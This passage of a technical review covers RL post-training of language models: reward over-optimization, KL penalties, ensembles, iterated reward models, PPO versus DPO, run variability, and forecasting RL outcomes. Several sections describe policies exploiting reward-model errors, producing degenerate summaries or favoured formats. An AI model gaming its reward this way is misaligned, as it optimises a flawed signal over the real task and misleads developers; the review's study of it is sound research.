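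Such a policy copies the starting model nearly all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer that the reward model overrates enormously. Suppose it gives answers with an error above t in a fraction 10/t of cases. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of t. The KL cost is roughly that fraction times the logarithm of how many times more common such answers have become. The cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

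| Error size t | Share of answers with such errors | KL if their starting probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can lower its KL divergence by using larger errors less often, but if the tail is light, larger errors are so much rarer that the divergence stays near 10.

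The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most results suggested light tails, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03 while adding more than 13 to the KL divergence, a very small gain for such a large divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases.

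Capping the reward prevents this failure but can cause others. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

Over-optimization can also happen when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, without any extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without bound. Gao and colleagues, however, saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, so some of the features that a reward model overrates also make answers worse.

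### Stopping early

The simplest defense is to stop training near the peak, which preserves the gain up to that point but cannot raise the peak. The stopping point doesn't have to be very precise. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, stopping at half or twice the best KL distance still keeps more than 90% of the gain.

A KL penalty had much the same effect in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. It made the policy settle sooner but did not change the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

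The penalty can also limit improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar setup but mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, they had to set the penalty's weight, beta, to 0.2 to prevent a decline, which gave up a significant part of the possible improvement.

### Fresh labels in rounds

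Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, explains that the original reward model learned from the starting model's answers, few of which deserved high scores, so it becomes unreliable as the policy improves. In each new round, people compare the current policy's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons before they continue training the policy.

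Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting the distance d equally over k rounds increases the gain by b·d·ln k. In the worked example at d = 4.5, one round gives a gain of 1.8, two give 3.0, three 3.8 and four 4.3, so each round adds less than the one before. The estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

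In later experiments, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimization tended to shrink with each round of retraining as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But results depended on which policy each round started from, and several of the options often failed to recover from early over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Every round needs new human labels, which take time and money to collect.

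### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If one of them overrates an answer and the others don't, their disagreement is a sign that the high score may be wrong. Suppose five models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, and all five score another answer 1.3. The first answer has the higher average, 1.64 to 1.3, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.3 to 0.9. The second also scores higher if half the variance is subtracted from the average, 1.3 to 0.94.

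Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Taking the plain average still led to over-optimization with the noisy labels, but the two more cautious rules prevented it. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A beta of 0.01, one-twentieth of what a single reward model required, was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance.

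These five models differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, and a gold model supplied their labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pre-trained five language models separately and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. On familiar data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when two with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

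That variety made ensembles more useful. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the average single reward model picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pre-training reached 87.3%, and one whose members had separate pre-training reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

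An ensemble of reward models doesn't help when all its members make the same mistake. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, and when the reward was for factual consistency instead, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble had scored these changes as improvements.

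The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues accounts for both results. Averaging n reward models scales the effect of their independent errors by 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. Adding models does not reduce the errors they all share.

Ensembles also use more memory and compute, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out, and pre-training each model separately takes far more compute. A lighter variant averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. The argument for it rests partly on an analogy with policies. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), averaging the parameters of several policies sometimes worked better than training one policy on a mix of rewards, and the researchers speculate that averaging reduces random variation.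 That result doesn't measure how well an averaged reward model resists over-optimization. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work on averaged reward models has covered only models with the same pre-training, which are the ones most likely to share errors.

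## Why do similar training runs give different models?

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and left them to finish tasks themselves. OpenAI replied that December on ChatGPT's official X account (Search Engine Journal). "Training chat models is not a clean industrial process," it wrote (CIO Dive). It said separate runs on the same datasets could produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, refusals, test scores and even political bias. It also called the work an "artisanal, multi-person effort" (The Decoder, *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*).

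This didn't explain the complaints, because OpenAI also said it had not updated GPT-4 Turbo since November 11. OpenAI gave no figures for how much its training runs differed. Most measurements of such differences come from researchers working with smaller, open models.

### Small differences that grow

Training programs use random numbers, which they generate from a starting number called a seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples, the initial values of any new layer (such as the one that turns a language model into a reward model) and the tokens the policy picks when it generates answers. In supervised fine-tuning, runs with different seeds learn from the same texts, but chance has a larger effect in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training material.

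Suppose a policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If it gets 16 attempts, there is a 44% chance that all of them fail. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the policy learns nothing from 16 failures. In a luckier run, one attempt succeeds and training makes that approach more likely. If the success rate rises to 10%, the chance that the next 16 attempts all fail drops to 19%, so the lucky run is likely to pull further ahead.

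Over thousands of problems, much of this luck averages out, so two runs can end with similar scores. The models may still have learned different approaches or writing habits, because each run reinforced whatever happened to succeed first.

### Details that papers leave out

Two teams that follow the same published method can also write different code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, lists 25 details of the data, code and training.

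Some of these details look trivial, such as the choice of padding token. Training software adds this token to short texts to bring them to a common length, and programmers often use the end-of-text token for it. The software ignores padding when it calculates the loss, so it also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model may never learn to stop. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, interferes with PPO. PPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update, but dropout changes that probability even if the parameters stay the same, so Huang and colleagues turned it off.

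The reward model was trained to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, so a summary without one had no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which they suspect the original code also did. This rule also discourages long summaries. An optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch made summaries shorter, and the AI judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often.

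Huang and colleagues trained with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimized and won less than 20% of their comparisons. Some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Those two runs looked successful in the training statistics because they had earned higher rewards, even after the KL penalty.

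The seed also changed the spread of the reward models' scores, though it barely changed their accuracy. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy was 66.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, while the spread of scores varied by about 15%. A wider spread has the same effect as a smaller beta, so the same beta allows more optimization in some runs than in others.

Published code doesn't remove such differences entirely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the post-training of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The version of the institute's code used in the rerun averaged the fine-tuning loss over the answer tokens in each small batch by default, whereas the institute's original run had summed it. Summing counts every token equally, but averaging makes each token in a batch with 100 answer tokens count ten times as much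 as one in a batch with 1,000. The researchers could identify the difference because the institute had published its training logs.

### PPO against DPO

Comparisons between PPO and DPO show how much such details can affect a conclusion. DPO did at least as well as PPO in its original tests, and DPO models went on to do well on academic benchmarks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found that PPO did better, but by very different margins.

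| Study | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Sentiment, summaries, single-turn dialogue | DPO equal or ahead |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, safety, competitive programming | PPO ahead, by a wide margin in programming |
| Ivison and colleagues | 11 benchmarks, with five preference datasets | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average |

Much of the disagreement comes from how well each team had PPO working. Xu and colleagues began with a common version of PPO and made three changes, one after another. They first rescaled each batch's advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Then they used larger batches. Finally, they let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy instead of staying fixed. They tested each version on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs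 passed the tests:

| Version of a 34-billion-parameter model | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

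A team that tried only basic PPO would have concluded that it makes a model worse at programming. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same three changes to PPO made little difference, raising the average reward-model score from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO. A developer who had tested PPO only on dialogue would have had little reason to make the changes.

DPO's results depend heavily on how well the starting model matches the preference data. In one safety test by Xu and colleagues, a model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset. PPO reached 99.5% without that step. On harder programming problems, DPO produced meaningless code and solved none, while PPO solved 22.4%. But PPO could test new programs throughout training, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct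 and incorrect ones, so the gap reflects different data as well as different algorithms.

Ivison and colleagues trained models with PPO and DPO on the same labeled data. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (2.5), so which method scores higher overall depends partly on which tests go into the average. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. When they trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

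The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Well-tuned PPO seems to do slightly better than DPO on ordinary preference data, and better by a larger margin when a program can check new answers, but poorly tuned PPO can do worse than DPO or even than no preference training.

### Differences that come from the test

The same model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine finished models repeatedly, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on small mathematics tests. One of these, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

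For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on this test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two runs of the same model will differ by more than that about a third of the time. If each score is the average of ten runs, that standard deviation falls to 2.1 points. Scores also depend on the computer used. The score of another small model, OpenRS-1.5B, changed by up to eight points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

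Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had built by applying reinforcement learning to the DeepSeek model. One group had reported gains of 10–15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Its score rose to 37.0% on the 2024 exam and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 exam. Reinforcement learning on base models did produce significant gains, but these often failed to carry over to the newer exam.

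These experiments show how large a measured difference has to be before it is evidence about the models. They don't show how much training runs differ, because they did not vary the training seed.

### When random rewards seem to work

The same training can also have opposite effects on different base models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

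Before this training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. The answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability.

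If clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping then stops some random decreases but no increases, so the token tends to become more likely. Habits that are already common can grow in this way without any information about which answers are correct. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

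Other researchers suggest that memorization explains the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems in pre-training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve answers it has memorized. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain them.

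The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

Some of the original gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the paper by Shao and colleagues, and several others on reinforcement learning, for their baselines. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Shao and colleagues also reached 64.4% without training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. Compared with that score, random rewards added about six points and correct rewards about 14. The comparison is rough, since a better prompt might also have raised the scores after training, but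 it suggests that much of the gain came from getting the model to use an ability it already had.

### Identical parameters, different probabilities

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. Both load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers.

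The order of addition matters because computers round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

The differences are usually small for each token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces them through a single sentence written by Qwen3-8B. But the probability of a long rollout is the product of thousands of token probabilities. If the logarithm of each token's probability has an independent error of about 0.01, the probability of a 100-token answer will typically be off by about 10%, and that of a 10,000-token answer by a factor of 2.7.

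The update then relies on wrong probabilities for the rollouts. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), this can destabilize training and make performance collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) also points out that training finds parameters that work well in the training program, but customers use the model through the faster program, where those parameters may not be the best.

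One remedy is to weight each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. If the training program gives a token 0.4 and the rollout program gave it 0.5, its weight is 0.8. Developers usually cap or discard extreme weights. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies, including making the two programs' arithmetic match exactly. For models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, developers can also record which subnetworks each token used during the rollout and use the same ones in training.

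Reweighting corrects the updates but does not close the gap between the training program and the one customers use. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* therefore recommends using FP16, another 16-bit format, in both programs. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers than bfloat16 but rounds in steps one-eighth as large.

### How developers find a recipe

Most companies say little about how they arrive at a training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI has published much more, through open projects including Tülu and Olmo. *Tulu 3* (2024) came with its data, code and recipe, partly because such information was scarce for most successful post-trained models.

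The study by Ivison and colleagues, from the same institute a few months earlier, shows how such a search works. They started from an earlier model, Tülu 2, and varied one component at a time. They compared the 14 preference datasets, then PPO and DPO on five of them, then four reward models, and finally different sets of prompts for PPO. They used the average score on 11 benchmarks to guide their choices. Searching this way takes much less compute than trying every combination. Four components with five options each make 625 combinations, but testing one component at a time takes about 20 runs.

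This kind of search can miss how components interact. Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO stage. This lowered the average score of a policy built on Llama 2 slightly, from 62.8 to 62.4, but the average for a policy built on Llama 3 fell from 65.8 to 58.9, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

Improving one part of a training run doesn't always improve the resulting model either. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, one with 70 billion parameters raised scores by 10.3 points and one with 13 billion raised them by 5.8. But when these two reward models were used to train policies with PPO, the policies' scores differed by only 0.6 points.

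Developers also have to decide when to stop training. In the same study, longer training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but lowered them on tests of mathematics and exact instruction-following. Developers can use an average score to choose a stopping point only after deciding how much each test should count. People also need to read the outputs, which is how Huang and colleagues discovered the summaries without spaces and Xu and colleagues found the meaningless code.

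The institute has since reused parts of the recipe in new models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how it adopted Tülu 3's best practices, switched to permissively licensed data and extended the reinforcement learning stage that uses verifiable rewards. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute kept the order of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It applied this sequence separately to a reasoning model and an ordinary assistant, using different fine-tuning data for each. It also trained a third version with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

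### Other engineering is empirical too

A fair reply to OpenAI's remark is that most engineering involves trial and error, and a process can be reliable even if nobody can derive it from theory. Aircraft designers test models in wind tunnels, and chemical engineers adjust temperatures and catalysts in pilot plants before building full-size ones. Developers also found their pre-training recipes by experiment.

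Engineers in established fields normally repeat their tests and state how much the results vary, but many post-training papers compare one run of a new method with one run of an old one. Hochlehnert and colleagues propose testing with at least ten seeds on small benchmarks, using a fixed software environment, tuning settings separately for each model, and publishing code and outputs. Repeating the training costs far more than repeating the tests, especially for a large model, so developers have a practical reason to do it less often.

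Some details have become standard. GRPO includes the advantage rescaling that made a large difference for Xu and colleagues, and developers can use DPO from shared libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL instead of writing their own code. Shared software removes many accidental differences between teams, but it can also spread an unnoticed default to everyone who uses it.

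## Can the result of a training run be forecast?

Developers routinely forecast the results of pre-training, because loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, following relationships called scaling laws. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. The exponent for training data was −0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%.

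A law of this kind is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Developers train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to the size they want to build. If models with 10 million and 100 million parameters have losses of 4.0 and 3.36, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84, and a model with 10 billion parameters should reach about 2.4. The small runs need careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how small runs led major studies to conflicting laws, though its own experiments gave usable laws from models with only a few million parameters.

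Post-training has no equally settled forecasting method. Developers usually judge reinforcement learning by the share of tasks a model completes. That share can't rise above 100%, so a straight line can't describe its growth for long.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a better curve. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) They trained models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Every 100 steps, they had the model make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate R followed this formula, where C is the compute used so far:

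R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain. B controls how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 hours, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. It reaches 0.50 at 30,000 hours and 0.56 at 100,000, so the last 70,000 hours add six percentage points, compared with 20 for the first 10,000.

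Now compare this recipe with a slower one that has a higher ceiling:

| GPU-hours | A = 0.6, Cmid = 10,000 | A = 0.7, Cmid = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 300,000 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

A developer who compared pass rates at 30,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run, because the curves cross at 70,000 hours. A good early estimate of A and Cmid would let the developer predict the crossing without training that far.

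### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a basic recipe similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time. Two changes raised the ceiling considerably. One was a different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates. The other was using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that trains on them. The 32-bit change raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as different ways of rescaling advantages or averaging the loss over tokens, mostly affected speed.

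They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied the scale of the training:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed training by this measure but raised the ceiling. The larger model passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

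Khatri and colleagues also undid the choices in ScaleRL one at a time. Nearly every version reached the same ceiling, within a 0.02 margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. Even restoring an older loss function mainly reduced speed, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. The same choice can therefore raise the ceiling in one recipe and mainly affect speed in another, so any fixed list of which choices change A and which change B is unreliable.

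### The 100,000-hour forecast

The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it. The forecast closely matched the rest of the run. The estimated ceiling was 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74 but didn't change the S-curve's.

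This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. The fitted values for this run (B of 1.70 and Cmid of 10,909) imply that the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. If its pass rate had started at 0.2, the second half of the run would have added only about two percentage points. The researchers fitted the shorter ScaleRL runs up to 8,000 hours and continued them to 16,000. Those runs had also made about 90% of their gain when the forecast began.

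The formula also assumes that training stays stable. The basic recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, and a version modeled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. The fitted curve doesn't predict these breakdowns, but Khatri and colleagues found a warning sign in the share of answers cut off by the length limit. In runs with the smaller batch size, training usually became unstable once that share reached 10–15%.

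### Forecasts of other runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested forecasts on a wider range of runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real training runs and had language models and curve-fitting programs predict each one from its first 20%. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error compared with repeating the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does no better than repeating the value scores 0.

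| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pre-training and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. In reinforcement learning, the best curve fitter removed only 13% of the error. The language models also had access to each run's settings, description and code, which accounted for about a third of the best model's advantage on reward curves. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

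These reinforcement learning runs came from more than 20 projects with different recipes, and forecasters saw less of each run than Khatri and colleagues did. The results therefore don't contradict the S-curve, but suggest it works best with a stable recipe and frequent, careful measurements. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the S-curve and a simpler straight-line law on their own runs. Forecasts to about twice the observed compute were good for mathematics and for averages over many tests, but less consistent for coding and planning.

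### One law for both stages of training

Khatri and colleagues forecast the rest of a run from its early part. Pre-training laws are more useful because they predict a large model's results from those of small ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for a law that could do this across both pre-training and post-training. They used chess because it let them train many small models with little compute and check every move.

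They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of working through possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they derived this law:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

C is the reinforcement learning compute, and Cref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives the pass rate at that amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If f gives 50% and g is 6 percentage points, a model with a tenth of the reference compute should solve 44% of the puzzles.

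Models with lower pre-training loss had higher pass rates after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the reference compute. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster, so better pre-training raised both parts of the formula. The best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning changed with the total available. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

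Under this law, each further gain of g takes ten times as much compute as the one before, the pattern behind Ord's prediction of a slowdown. The straight line can't continue forever, and it already failed on easy puzzles that strong models nearly always solved. Shen and colleagues used it because most of their runs ended well before leveling off, and they could not reliably estimate the S-curve's ceiling from such runs. Khatri and colleagues estimated the ceiling from runs that had already made most of their gains. A developer may therefore be unable to estimate the ceiling until a run is fairly close to it.

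Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, saving versions after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They found the same pattern, but because they used only one model size, they couldn't test whether the law predicts the results of larger language models from those of smaller ones.

### What a base model can reach

Developers can also base a forecast on what others have achieved with similar base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science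 questions.

The researchers then checked whether estimates from one period held for models released in the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the estimated limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, so estimates based on older models were too low. The researchers checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also covered, so this doesn't show that the method can forecast larger models. The estimates also describe what the most successful teams achieve, and another team's run may do much worse.

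Developers can also test base models directly. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and two universities used successful attempts by post-trained coding agents to rank base models. The rankings closely matched the models' scores after post-training on real software problems, though the comparison covered only ten pairs of base and post-trained models.

### Dividing a fixed budget

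A forecast based on total compute also leaves out how a developer divides it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) split similar budgets in different ways between generating rollouts, updating the policy and calculating rewards. With simple rule-based rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the most reward when about 72% of compute went to updates. When a second model scored each step of the working, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because running that model used some of the budget.

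The best division also depended on how success was measured. More updates often gave the most correct final answers, but a middle setting gave the best-rated reasoning. The best accuracy for each type of reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, and chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim a general law, and their small pilot runs did not lead to a recipe that beat their baseline in new tests.

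For agents, the kind of data matters too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a separate power law for each kind, based on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Adding environments helped most (exponent 0.41), and adding attempts at the same tasks helped least (exponent 0.11).

### More labels and larger reward models

Learning from preferences has been harder to forecast. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies and reward models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from both human preferences and the correctness of answers. For a 9-billion-parameter policy, increasing the reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters raised the average score on five tests from 52.3 to 53.5. On a test of general preferences, the smaller reward model did better.

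Larger policies gained less, and with the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Rewards rose steadily throughout training, but test scores improved quickly at first and then leveled off, so forecasting the reward would have been little help in predicting the scores.

Newer work has found smoother curves for reward models themselves. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using votes as preferences. On tests of spotting flawed answers, loss followed a power law, falling as data and model size grew. Among tests with definite answers, more showed this pattern for the larger models than for the smaller ones. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend.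 Wang and colleagues suggest that style influences larger models less, while the people and AI judges used in some of these tests favor longer or richer answers.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model's validation loss also closely followed a power law as the model's size and compute grew. But neither a lower reward model loss nor more prompts guarantees a better policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse.

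More labels help, but slowly. Under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues found with simulated labels, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

### Tone, honesty and refusals

Nearly all these curves forecast scores on tasks like those in training. Khatri and colleagues took their test problems from the same collection as their training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition rose along with the pass rate, but runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while the pass rate was still rising. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

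None of this work forecasts whether a model will become more flattering, admit uncertainty or refuse reasonable requests. Developers could fit a curve to a refusal rate, but they would first need a set of requests that represents what users will ask. The best rate lies somewhere between 0% and 100%, so the curve has no natural ceiling. Developers also can't fit a curve to a behavior that nobody has thought to measure.

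Some researchers try to predict such behavior from the training data instead. According to *From Data to Behavior* (2026), neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot the signals in a dataset that lead to unintended behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports some success at predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model behave badly across many situations, but the forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. The tests used supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and nobody has tested the method on reinforcement learning.

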